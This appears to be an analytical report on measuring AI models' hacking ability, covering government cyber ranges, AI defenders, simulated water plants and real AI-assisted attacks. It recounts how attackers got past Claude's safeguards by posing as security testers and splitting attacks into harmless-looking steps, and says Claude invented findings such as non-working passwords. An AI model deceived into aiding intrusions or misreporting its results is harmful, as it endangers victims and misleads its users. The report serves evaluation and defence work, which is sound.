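| Model | Tokens per run | Average steps (of 32) | Full solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 | None |
| Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 | None |
| Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | None in 10 runs |
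| Mythos Preview, first version | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |

If the log-linear trend continued, Opus 4.6 would need about a billion tokens per run to match Mythos Preview's average. The new model therefore raised the average about as much as a tenfold increase in token budget would have. Mythos Preview's runs also varied widely. Three reached step 32, so the other seven must have stopped at about step 18 on average.

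The Decoder reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview solved the range in 6 of 10 runs. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, gentic.news reported 2 of 10, and the slightly later *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported 3 of 10. Ten runs per model are too few to rank them. If two models each had a 45% chance of solving the range on any run, their totals over ten runs would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time.

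The human baseline is also imprecise. The paper estimates that an expert would need 14 hours, while the April evaluation estimates 20 hours for what both describe as the same 32 steps.

AISI concluded from the first solutions only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it has access to them. The range had no defenders and few defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI said it would move on to hardened and defended networks, because undefended ones would soon be too easy to reveal differences between the best models.

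### Zero Energy

The hardest of the new ranges, Zero Energy, simulates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpecterOps helped build it and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The network follows many standard defensive practices. Its biggest difference from The Last Ones is that nobody planted an attack route, so an attacker has to find a weakness that the builders did not know about or did not think was usable.

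When nobody has planned an attack route through a network, a success is more impressive and a failure is harder to interpret. If no model had solved Zero Energy, AISI could not have told whether the models lacked the skill or the network had no exploitable weakness. Partial progress is also harder to score, because evaluators can't list the route's steps in advance.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the results for three OpenAI models.

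| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs solved | None | 11 of 11 completed | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost of model use | – | $429 | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra was cheaper because it finished sooner, as both models cost a median of $10 to $11 per hour. Its median cost of $168 would pay for about 40 minutes of an expert's time at the $500,000 a year that Google DeepMind researchers assumed in their study of attack costs.

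Some news stories contrasted the five hours with the five months of construction. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares passing a test with building it, so the contrast does not show how AI compares with human attackers.

The models also worked in a way AISI had not seen in its ranges before. They treated the network as an open research problem, forming hypotheses, running experiments, and building or repairing their own tools. The lack of internet access may have contributed, since a model that cannot download a missing tool has to make one. But GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the range, though AISI says it might have with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

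Several features of the test made the attack easier than it would be against a real company:

- **A head start.** By mistake, AISI configured the network so that the models could reach more internal systems at the start than it had intended. They had no passwords, but in effect they began as an intruder who is already inside. The result therefore says little about getting in from the internet. If GPT-6.2 Astra managed that in only one attempt out of five, its overall success rate could not exceed 20%, however well it did afterwards.
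- **No defenders.** The network had automated security controls, but nobody watched for intruders or responded to them.
- **A small network.** Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks, so there was less to search.

The network's small size also made the test harder for the models, because a larger network offers more ways in. It had no cloud services and no real users who could fall for a deceptive email. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" on what the models can do. That is right for an attacker's ability inside a network of this kind, but an attack on a defended company could be much less likely to succeed than the test suggests.

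AISI plans to give the next version two starting points, one outside the network and one inside, which would show how much the mistake mattered. It also expects to test models from other companies. Until it does, Zero Energy can't be used to tell whether OpenAI's models are ahead of Anthropic's or Google's.

### What 12 out of 12 supports

A perfect record does not imply a success rate of 100%. If a model solves the range with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that it solves all 12 is *p*¹². Statisticians look for the value of *p* at which a perfect record would be only 5% likely:

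*p*¹² = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78.

The result therefore supports a success rate above about 78%, with 95% confidence. For GPT-6 Astra's 11 out of 11, the same calculation gives 76%. The success counts can't show which model is more reliable. The differences in time and cost are more informative, although runs vary widely. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took about a third of its median time.

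The calculation also helps interpret failures. A model that fails all 12 attempts could still have a success rate of up to 22%, which is enough for a criminal who can try again for a few hundred dollars.

More runs would narrow the range cheaply. Supporting a success rate above 95% would take 59 successful runs in a row, which would cost about $10,000 at the median cost per run.

However, more runs on Zero Energy would not show how the model would do on other networks. A government probably cares about the share of similarly defended companies that the model could break into, and AISI has tested only one network, with one success. A model that could break into only 5% of such networks would have a 5% chance of producing this result, so the 95% lower bound on that share is 5% instead of 78%. Even this assumes that Zero Energy is a random draw from the networks of interest.

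AISI would need successes on 12 different networks to support a figure of 78% for companies in general. At five months per network, one team would need five years. Real networks share software and common mistakes, so an expert who studied how the models got in could reasonably judge that the method would work elsewhere. But that judgement would be about the particular weaknesses, and repeating the attack 12 times on the same network would add little to it.

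### OpenAI's "critical" rating

OpenAI's system card of 17 November 2026 placed both GPT-6.2 models, Astra and the cheaper Sol, at the "critical" level for cyber, two weeks before AISI published its results on 1 December. AISI had tested Astra between 10 and 13 November, before OpenAI released it. Zero Energy matters because a government body with no model to sell reached the same conclusion as the developer.

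AISI thinks Zero Energy supports the rating, in particular by showing one of the two abilities in OpenAI's definition: carrying out a novel attack from start to finish against a hardened target, given only a general goal. Showing the other ability, exploiting zero-days in many critical systems, would require tests on many real systems rather than on a single invented company.

AISI's reading is open to two reasonable objections. The attack begins inside the network, so it is not quite "from start to finish". The network also has a serious configuration error, which makes it an odd example of a hardened target, although real companies that follow good practice also make such errors.

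The testing company Irregular reached a different result with the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". In AISI's test, the same model solved Zero Energy in every completed run. The findings are compatible if Irregular's targets were better protected or its agents had less time. The comparison also depends on what "hardened" means, and developers and testers have no shared specification for it. The two results would be much easier to compare if both testers listed the controls on each network and which ones the attacker defeated.

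Even so, the rating seems justified. OpenAI treats a model as over a threshold unless it can rule this out, and it could hardly have ruled it out after 12 successes in 12 runs.

The rating led to restrictions on who can use the model's full abilities. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off. According to Thesis9, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter limits on risky security help and offers a more permissive version only to approved security professionals, whose use it continues to monitor. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

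A refusal rate for single requests is hard to apply to a 15-hour attack. The attacker can reword a refused request and try again, but the attack also takes a very large number of actions, and the model or a monitor could stop it at any of them. Rerunning Zero Energy with the safeguards on, and with a skilled person trying to get around them, would directly measure how much protection they provide.

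### Adding defenders

The most important thing missing from both of AISI's ranges is an active defender. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) added an AI defender in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*. They ran an AI attacker through a set of networks alone, then repeated some of the attacks while the defender was active. The defender could close weaknesses, watch for intruders and respond to them.

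The attacker had an entry point and a set of goals but no script. Working alone, it captured all five flags in a small training network within 77 minutes and about half of the 27 flags in a larger, 15-machine network. On MHBench, a free platform for simulated networks, it captured 67 of 164 flags across eight networks, including every flag in the small and medium-sized ones.

On MHBench, the researchers tried three ways of placing the defender:

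- one agent on a machine through which the attacker has to pass
- one agent on every machine, each working without contact with the others
- one agent with full control of every machine in the network

They also used two unpublished scenarios from CYBER RANGES, a company that runs exercises for armed forces and governments. The table compares the attacker's results, using the most effective placement for MHBench.

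| Network | Attacker alone | With an AI defender |
|---|---|---|
| MHBench, 6 machines | All flags | No flags |
| MHBench, 30 machines | All flags | No flags |
| Military intelligence scenario | 16 machines | No machines |
| Company scenario, 13 machines | 11 machines | About 6 machines, at a third of the speed |

The zeros on MHBench show the value of patching more than of detection and response. Opus 4.6, the leading model that the researchers used as a defender, finished its first round of repairs 4 to 15 minutes into a one-hour session. If it closed the planted holes before the attacker reached them, the attacker faced a different, better protected network, which is a real benefit of AI defence. The company scenario is probably the best guide to a contest between an intruder and a security team, and there the attacker still took about half of what it took without a defender.

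The study scored flags and compromised machines, so a defender that made the network unusable would score very well. In a real company, staff would complain within minutes if a security tool shut down the file server, and a hospital might be unable to tolerate any interruption. A range with simulated users trying to work would show how much a defence disrupts them.

Results for a smaller model, alias2-mini, show that the defender's skill matters in some networks and hardly at all in others. As an attacker, it captured no flags on MHBench and only one of 27 in the larger training network. As a defender on MHBench, it stopped the attacker as often as Opus 4.6 did, because closing known kinds of holes with full access to a machine is much easier than finding a way in. In the company scenario, it detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6. But it failed to change the stolen passwords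 and locked itself out, and the attacker compromised 11 machines, as many as with no defender.

Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes AI-based security software, and the others include CYBER RANGES staff. Both companies benefit if customers conclude that fixed ranges are obsolete and that small models make good defenders. However, the result for the company scenario reflects poorly on alias2-mini.

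Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that such ranges will stay difficult without constant redesign, because better models improve defenders as well as attackers. They cite an earlier contest that showed no significant difference between AI attackers and defenders. This is weak support, since a small contest can easily miss a difference.

A test whose difficulty rises with the models can also hide how much attackers have improved. Suppose the attacker takes half of the machines both this year and next, with a better model on each side next year. The score would stay the same, but next year's attacker could overrun companies that still have this year's defences, which would be most companies. Evaluators could avoid this by running each new attacker against a defender that never changes, to measure how fast attackers are improving, and against the best defender available, to see whether defenders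 can keep up.

Adding defenders to Zero Energy would probably change the results, though it is hard to say by how much. In Irregular's tests of evasion, the skill of escaping notice, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. On Zero Energy, where nobody was monitoring the network, GPT-6 Astra solved every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none. GPT-6 Astra seems to have improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in finding ways through a network, and a security team might have removed much of that advantage.

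Speed would also matter. A team that takes a day to act on an alert would be too late to stop GPT-6.2 Astra's median run of 15.4 hours, but would interrupt GPT-6 Astra's run of 42.6 hours. Evaluators could learn something about this without building a defender. They would record the time of the first alert that a competent analyst would act on, then count how many runs had reached the goal by then, an hour later, and a day later.

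### What five months of building bought

Both Astra models solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used it. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote in a post that Constantin quotes. By contrast, The Last Ones had been hard enough to distinguish between models released over about 20 months.

AISI's estimates imply that the length of hacking task the best models can complete has recently doubled every 40 to 91 days, depending on the token budget. Over five months, that is a threefold to fourteenfold increase. Designers who base a range's difficulty on today's models will therefore finish one that is already too easy. They would have to make it several times harder, without a model they could use to test whether it was too hard.

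If AISI had had the Zero Energy range ready when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July, the range would have been unsolved. But OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra by September, so even with the best possible timing, the range would have stayed unsolved for about two months.

Almost all of the cost comes from building the range. Suppose that five engineers, each costing $200,000 a year, worked on it for five months. Their pay would be about $420,000, while the 12 runs with GPT-6.2 Astra cost roughly $2,000. Evaluators should therefore try to run many different tests on each network they build. They could change its weaknesses, start the attacker in different places, switch defensive tools on and off, or add a defender. Each variant would cost far less than a new range and would also show which defences work. That information could help a company choose between faster patching and better monitoring, which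 a single success rate could not do.

Testing on variants of one network only partly solves the problem of relying on a single network, because the variants still share most of its design. Evaluators can also test AI agents on real networks with the owners' permission. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite a trial on a university network of 8,000 machines, in which a team of AI agents did better than 9 of 10 human testers. A real network has users, forgotten servers and a security team, and nobody has to build it. But the owner has to accept the risk of damage, and evaluators can't reset the network between runs or let an agent complete a destructive attack.

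A range's value also depends on more than how long it stays unsolved. A range harder than any real company's network would help rank models but would be a poor basis for estimating harm. If Zero Energy is better protected than a typical water utility or hospital, a model that solves it has already passed the level that matters for those victims, and a harder range would add little. The absence of defenders, users and cloud services is a bigger obstacle to estimating risk than a lack of difficulty. Without waiting for a harder test, the NCSC responded to the result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience.

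Zero Energy will also remain useful for testing weaker models, especially open ones, which criminals can run without safeguards or monitoring. AISI has estimated that the best open models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds for this kind of attack, an open model will be able to solve Zero Energy, as GPT-6 Astra can, between about January and April 2027.

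## Attacks on simulated industrial plants

GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on Zero Energy took place entirely on an office network. An intruder on a water company's office network can read its files and stop it from sending bills. But flooding a street or contaminating the supply requires control of the operational technology (OT) that runs the pumps and valves, and skill at attacking office networks doesn't necessarily transfer to OT.

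### From the office to the pumps

Suppose an attacker inside the office network wants to make a water tank overflow. Several things stand in the way:

- **Separate networks.** Well-run plants keep the control network apart from the office, with only a few guarded connections. In an attack on the water utility of Monterrey, Mexico, an AI model found an interface to the industrial systems, but SecurityWeek reports that all its attempts to log in failed.
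- **Unfamiliar equipment.** Pumps and valves take orders from *programmable logic controllers* (PLCs), small rugged computers that read sensors and switch machinery on and off. They use protocols that most office computers never do.
- **The process itself.** A controller may identify a valve only by a number. The attacker has to work out which tank it fills and what else changes when it opens.
- **Safety devices.** A float switch can cut the power to a pump when the water gets too high, whatever the controller orders.
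- **Manual overrides.** Staff can walk to the valve and close it by hand.

Physical processes also give the staff time. If the tank has room for another 2,000 cubic metres and fills 500 cubic metres an hour faster than customers drain it, it overflows after four hours. An operator who looks at the tank every two hours would notice before then.

Even professional attackers have achieved less than their access might suggest. In 2016 Russian military intelligence blacked out Kyiv with malware written for power systems, the first known blackout caused by code. According to *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, the power was out for several hours and the attack did no lasting damage.

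These obstacles protect a plant much better against deliberate damage than against disruption. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) points out that industrial systems can be so sensitive to unexpected traffic that even a failed attack interrupts service. NotPetya was written to wreck ordinary Windows computers, but it also disrupted Maersk's cranes. A threat model for a plant should therefore specify which kind of harm it covers, since an attacker can stop a pump without understanding how it works.

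### What a faithful testbed needs, and what it costs

An industrial testbed needs to simulate the physical process. Otherwise, evaluators can record that an AI agent sent a command to open a valve, but not whether the tank overflowed. Software can calculate the flows and water levels and feed them to emulated controllers. Ghanem of AISI mentioned emulating controller hardware to see whether an agent could affect it.

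Tests with real controllers are more realistic, because an emulated controller has only the quirks its designers knew about. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, has built a scale model of a water treatment plant for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The model has working pumps, valves, tanks, sensors and controllers. It uses air in place of ozone and LEDs in place of the ultraviolet lamps that disinfect the water. PNNL says the model can reproduce badly treated water, an overflowing tank or operators losing track of what the plant is doing. Singapore has had a similar replica, with six treatment stages, since 2015, according to the security company Kaspersky.

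The builders also need people who have run a plant, and such people are scarce. Someone who has never worked in one might leave out the float switch and make the attack too easy, or assume that staff respond to every alarm and make it too hard. Ghanem suspects that few good ranges exist partly because the people who could build them are busy defending real systems, which he thinks is probably the right use of their time.

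Stotles' *Cyber Evaluations*, a listing of a UK government contract, shows that Hack The Box received £590,500 to design range scenarios for critical national infrastructure. The government wanted realistic networks and tasks, a working solution to each task, an automatic grader, and estimates of how skilled a person would have to be to solve each one.

Evaluations take longer on physical hardware than in software. Evaluators can start ten copies of a software range at once, but on a single physical plant, ten runs as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median on Zero Energy would take more than six days, plus the time to drain the tanks and restore the controllers after each run. Testing every model on a software copy and repeating only the successful attacks on the hardware would take less time.

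### Cooling Tower

AISI's Cooling Tower range simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that the most recent models it tested, up to February 2026, completed 1.2 to 1.4 steps on average, and the best run reached three. Earlier models had not reliably completed any.

In April 2026 the first version of Mythos Preview, which had just solved the 32-step office range, failed to solve Cooling Tower. AISI noted that the model got stuck in the ordinary IT part of Cooling Tower, so the failure did not necessarily reflect a lack of skill at attacking industrial systems. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 also failed in the IT steps.

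Any range that an attacker has to complete in order has this weakness. A model that would excel at step 6 gets no credit for it if it never passes step 3. Evaluators could start some runs directly on the control network, which would measure the two skills separately and show how much network separation protects a plant.

In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs, the first solutions by any model. The observed success rate is 30%, but ten runs leave a wide range of possible true rates. To find the limits of a 95% confidence interval, statisticians look for two values:

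- the lowest rate at which three or more successes in ten would still happen 2.5% of the time, which is about 7%
- the highest rate at which three or fewer successes would still happen 2.5% of the time, which is about 65%

At a true rate of 7%, an attacker with ten independent attempts would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. At 65%, success would be almost certain. Both rates would be alarming if failure had no consequences, as is nearly the case with a puzzle. At a real plant, a failed attempt could crash a controller or bring an engineer to the site, and the attacker might not get a second attempt. The success rate of a single attempt therefore matters more for a plant than for an office, but ten runs give a poor estimate of it.

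The small numbers also make it hard to say how much the newer version had improved. If AISI had given each version ten runs and they were equally good, the newer one would get all three successes by chance about 10% of the time. The newer version also solved the office range twice as often, which is stronger evidence of improvement.

Open models were well behind. In the summer, AISI found that GLM-5.2, the best open model it had tested, performed about as well on its ranges as Anthropic's Opus 4.5 from November 2025. Models of that generation rarely got past the second step of Cooling Tower.

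Like the office range, Cooling Tower had no active defenders. Estimating physical harm would require at least a simulated operator who sees the plant's readings and can shut the plant down. Evaluators could then report how long the operator took to notice the attack and what had happened in the plant by then.

### Tests by security companies

The newest industrial results come from companies. In October 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen tested AI models in an isolated industrial laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios. In one case they reached the control network just over 16 minutes after a break-in at the edge of the network. They adapted when something blocked them and moved physical equipment.

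This goes further than completing a software range, because the commands reached real machinery. But moving equipment does not necessarily damage it. Plants open and close valves all day, and most valves can be in the wrong position for a while without hurting anyone. The short time could mean either that the models were very good or that the barrier between the networks was weak. Booz Allen sells security services, so it has an interest in the more worrying explanation. A published list of each laboratory's barriers and safety devices would let outsiders compare the result with Cooling Tower.

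The security company Frenos tested something easier to repeat, which was whether models could plan an industrial attack without carrying it out. It gave ten models information about possible targets and asked them to work out the steps to a given objective. Sabin reports the share of attempts that produced a complete plan:

| Models | Successful plans |
|---|---|
| Best three | About 90% |
| Three others that Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
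| Best foreign open model | 36.2% |
| Best US open model | 5.2% |

Frenos ran 2,520 attempts at complete plans. If it divided them equally among the models, each model made 252, and a score of 30% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. These results are far more precise than those from Cooling Tower, and the gap between the best three models and the others is much too large to be due to chance.

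The cause of the gap is less clear. Some models may have refused to help, in which case their low scores would reflect good safeguards rather than poor ability. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot check this. A plan that is correct on paper can also fail at the first controller that behaves unexpectedly. But Frenos used fairly simple software to guide the models, and its technical chief, Harry Thomas, thinks better tools could have raised the scores.

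### Forescout's controller

Forescout, which sells security for industrial and other connected devices, published an experiment in September 2026 that shows what can go wrong at the controller. Its researchers already had a working attack on one PLC model. They asked Claude to adapt the attack to a similar model, and gave it the original attack, the second controller's software and the device itself.

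Claude needed a lot of help from the researchers. With Sonnet 4.6, they got only as far as crashing the controller. They then switched to the stronger Opus 4.6, showed it where the flaw was in the software, supplied technical context and steered it away from dead ends. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in model use. Once Claude got past the main obstacle, it produced two working demonstrations in 12 minutes. Forescout's research head, Daniel dos Santos, told Cybersecurity Dive that the AI "needed the researcher's help to focus on what to exploit and how."

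Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have finished sooner and more cheaply without AI. Nobody did the task without AI for comparison, so the experiment doesn't measure uplift. It also used models from early 2026, and newer ones would probably need less guidance. Evaluators could track this by repeating the task with each new model and counting how often an expert has to step in.

The researchers then asked Claude to extend the attack, and one of its attempts permanently disabled the controller. A hacking benchmark would record this as a failure, but in a plant it might have stopped a pump until someone replaced the controller. Tests on industrial systems should therefore also record the damage done in unsuccessful runs, because this may be the most likely way for an unskilled attacker with an AI agent to cause harm.

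Forescout chose a difficult method that attackers seldom need. Many controllers accept commands sent through the same protocols that engineers use. A few weeks earlier, hackers had disrupted water utilities in 12 US states by attacking controllers exposed to the internet. But running code on the controller itself gives an attacker finer control. Forescout had earlier built its original attack into a hypothetical case in which an intruder defeats the safeguards on a movable bridge. That work took considerable expertise, so a model that could do it unaided would remove one of the obstacles that now limit physical damage.

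### Rebuilding an attack on a water plant

PNNL has used its model water plant for a defensive exercise with Claude. After an attack, defenders usually receive a written description of what happened. To test whether their new protections would stop it, they have to rebuild the attack and run it against a copy of their system, a process called *adversary emulation*. This can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars, according to PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026).

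The laboratory's researchers built a tool called ALOHA around Claude. A defender types in a description of an attack, and ALOHA turns it into a series of actions and carries them out in an isolated environment. The defenders then strengthen their protections and have ALOHA attack again, until the attack no longer works.

The test at the water plant involved an attack of more than 100 steps. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* gives PNNL's estimate that ALOHA reconstructed the attack in three hours instead of several weeks. If "several weeks" means two working weeks of 40 hours, the tool was about 27 times as fast as people would have been. The human time is an estimate, not a measurement of a team doing the same work.

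Accounts of the exercise differ on what took three hours. Anthropic says reconstructing the attack did, PNNL's press release says defending against it did, and SIGNAL Media's *AI Reinvents Complex Cyber Attack Replication for Critical Infrastructure Protection* says completing it did. Anthropic's version best fits the tool's purpose. The difference matters to plant operators because reconstructing an attack only shows which protections need work, and installing them could take much longer.

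The exercise, run in the summer of 2025, used Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model than those that averaged fewer than two steps on Cooling Tower. Sonnet 4 could manage more than 100 steps because it had a description of the attack and a set of tools prepared by the researchers. It showed some initiative when one of the tools failed, finding another known way to get the same result. But most of the difficulty of Cooling Tower lies in working out what to do, and Sonnet 4 was given that information in advance.

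The exercise is therefore weak evidence about whether AI can attack a water plant by itself, but better evidence about what it can do for someone with good instructions. PNNL's Kristopher Willis told SIGNAL Media that ALOHA could turn a leaked manual from the ransomware group Conti into working attack procedures in about an hour, a task that had once taken a person 20 to 30 days. Criminals with a similar tool could do the same, so a threat model should consider groups in which one expert writes the instructions and many less skilled people run them.

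### Which sectors have a testbed

Simulated plants cover water better than most other sectors. In a review of how AI changes the risks to critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, list six representative sectors (2026, in *SoK*). The table compares their list with the five physical models PNNL has built.

| Sector | PNNL's physical models |
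|---|---|
| Water | Water treatment, wastewater |
| Energy | Hydroelectric dam |
| Transport | Seaport, freight rail |
| Communications | None |
| Healthcare | None |
| Financial services | None |

The gaps exist partly because PNNL's task is to model places that run on industrial controllers. Banks have few of these, and a good office range may be enough to test an attack on a bank. Hospitals are a more worrying omission because they combine office computers with medical devices and ventilation, and an interruption can quickly endanger patients. Even when a sector has a model, it may represent the wrong kind of facility. For example, a model of a dam is a poor substitute for a model of the electricity network that attackers shut down in Kyiv.

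A model of a single plant cannot show how a failure spreads to other systems. Thapa and colleagues argue that much of the risk comes from connections between systems, such as shared software and services that depend on one another. If an attacker stopped a water plant's pumps for a day, the damage could be far greater outside the plant than inside, because firefighters and power stations need water. A testbed could show that such an attack is possible, but the operators of the services that depend on the plant would have to estimate the damage outside it.

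Existing training centres could fill some of the gaps at lower cost than new ones. Idaho National Laboratory (INL) has taught people to defend industrial systems since 2007, and its *Cyber escape rooms* reports that one of its courses had run 233 times. INL adjusts the hints in its escape rooms so that the rooms are neither too easy nor too hard for groups, and designs the rooms so that nobody can solve one alone. AI evaluators would need versions that have no hints and include attack as well as defence. They could then compare an AI agent with groups of people who work in real plants.

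## What real attacks show about the tests

Real attacks include most of what simulated networks and plants leave out, such as employees, security teams and attackers with their own goals. But they have no comparison group without AI, and the people who could describe them best often have reasons to keep quiet, so what outsiders can learn from an attack depends on who kept the records.

### Where the evidence comes from

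| Source | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies' logs | Every request that an attacker sent to that company's model | Work by hand, other companies' models, and models on the attacker's own machines |
| Incident responders | Files and traces on the victim's network, and sometimes the attacker's own server | Attacks that nobody noticed or paid to investigate; often, whether AI wrote a script |
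| National cyber agencies | Reports from many victims, combined with intelligence | Victims who stay silent |
| Breach notifications | Leaks of personal data that companies have to report by law | Sabotage, failed attacks and, usually, any use of AI |

The essay *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* rates AI companies' logs as the clearest of these sources. Google DeepMind's records of Gemini misuse are one example. The essay also cites a US Justice Department finding that victims report only 15% of cybercrime to the police. At that rate, 100 reported attacks would imply about 670 in total. But the rate must vary a great deal, because a company can hardly hide an attack that leaves it without computers for a week but may never notice that someone copied its files.

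### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group was using Claude Code to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations and got into "a handful".

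The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing clients' defences. Their software split each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a server or checking a password, that looked harmless on their own. Humans chose the targets and approved the move from scanning to attacking, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take. Claude did the rest, which Anthropic estimates at 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

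Handing 80% to 90% of the work to Claude would let the same team run five to ten times as many attacks if only the operators' time limited them, but the real gain was probably smaller. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work, so someone had to check them. The human share of the work may also have been larger than estimated, because Anthropic inferred it from the speed and pattern of requests to Claude and could not see what the operators did by hand or with other models.

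The figure doesn't measure uplift either, because nobody knows how many of the 30 organisations the group would have breached without AI. Anthropic suggests that less experienced groups could now attempt something similar, since the attackers relied mostly on free security tools. That may be right, but the case is evidence about skilled attackers, because this group was well funded and had built its own software to coordinate Claude.

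Outsiders can check little of this, because the report names no victims and does not explain how Anthropic identified the group. Anthropic also chooses which cases to publish. A catalogue entry for its misuse report of September 2026 lists 37 groups or campaigns but gives no count of those left out.

### The water utility at Monterrey

The best evidence about an industrial target comes from *AI in the Breach*, published in May 2026 by Dragos, which sells security for industrial networks. Gambit Security had recovered a large collection of material from a campaign against Mexican government bodies, partly by getting into the attacker's private servers. It asked Dragos to examine the part that concerned Monterrey's water and drainage utility. Dragos analysed more than 350 artifacts, most of them malicious scripts written by AI.

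An attacker broke into a utility's office network in January 2026 and asked Claude to explore it. Claude found a server running vNode, software that passes data between industrial equipment and office computers. Nobody had told it to look for industrial systems, but it recognised the server as a possible route to them and a valuable target. The login page asked only for a password. Claude read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of default passwords and guesses based on details of the utility, and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the industrial systems.

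Claude also wrote the main attack tool, a 17,000-line program with 49 modules, all based on publicly known techniques. A second program, for controlling compromised machines, went from a basic version to a fully working one within two days. In Dragos's judgement, AI cut the time needed to develop such tools from days or weeks to hours, but nobody tested this by repeating the work without AI.

Models of that period averaged fewer than two steps on AISI's Cooling Tower range. At Monterrey, Claude got through the office network to the edge of the plant. The comparison is loose because the networks were different, but a person was directing Claude at Monterrey, whereas the models on the range worked alone. Tests of a model working alone can underestimate how much it helps an attacker who directs it.

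Claude found the login page without help from an expert but never got past it, so nobody learned whether it could have operated a pump. Ari Ben Am, a fellow at a Washington think tank, told Cybersecurity Dive (2026) that attackers "no longer need specialized operational technology and industrial control system knowledge", but the case does not show that AI can replace that knowledge. Gambit also found that the attacker had breached several of the campaign's other victims by hand, so AI was not essential to every break-in.

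The attacker also divided the work between two companies' models. OpenAI told Infosecurity Magazine that its GPT-4.1 had summarised and analysed material from the compromised systems (*OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*). Such requests resemble ordinary office work, so OpenAI would have learned little about the attack from its own logs alone.

Secondary accounts can introduce errors. Expert Insights' *Anthropic’s Claude Helped Adversary Map OT Path During Mexican Water Utility Breach* (2026) dates the breach to late 2024 and says Dragos blames a group called Bauxite Limeade, but Dragos gives January 2026 and says the attacker is unknown. Some public databases depend on such accounts. OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026), for example, is an entry with an AI-generated summary in an incident monitor that draws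 on press articles. Its dates are correct, but an entry based on an article with the wrong date would have made AI seem capable of such an attack more than a year too early.

### The rise since September 2026

ARTEX is an open-source program that lets a language model use hacking tools to pursue a goal stated in plain words. Its developer released it in the summer of 2026 for security testing and later withdrew it because criminals were using it, but copies continued to spread. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that some attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. According to the text of the alert in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), attackers using ARTEX stole the personal data of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another case, they tried to sign in to the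 systems of more than 2,250 organisations through ConnectWise, a software supplier.

On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Some caused downtime and others gave the attacker a foothold for later use, according to Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), published on 5 December, describes campaigns against several infrastructure sectors since at least October. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI (Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). CISA reported "numerous" attacks, and the FBI gave no count.

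Japan does publish counts. The table uses figures from the Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向*, a summary of recent data leaks caused by unauthorised access.

| 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Leaks affecting over 1 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 |
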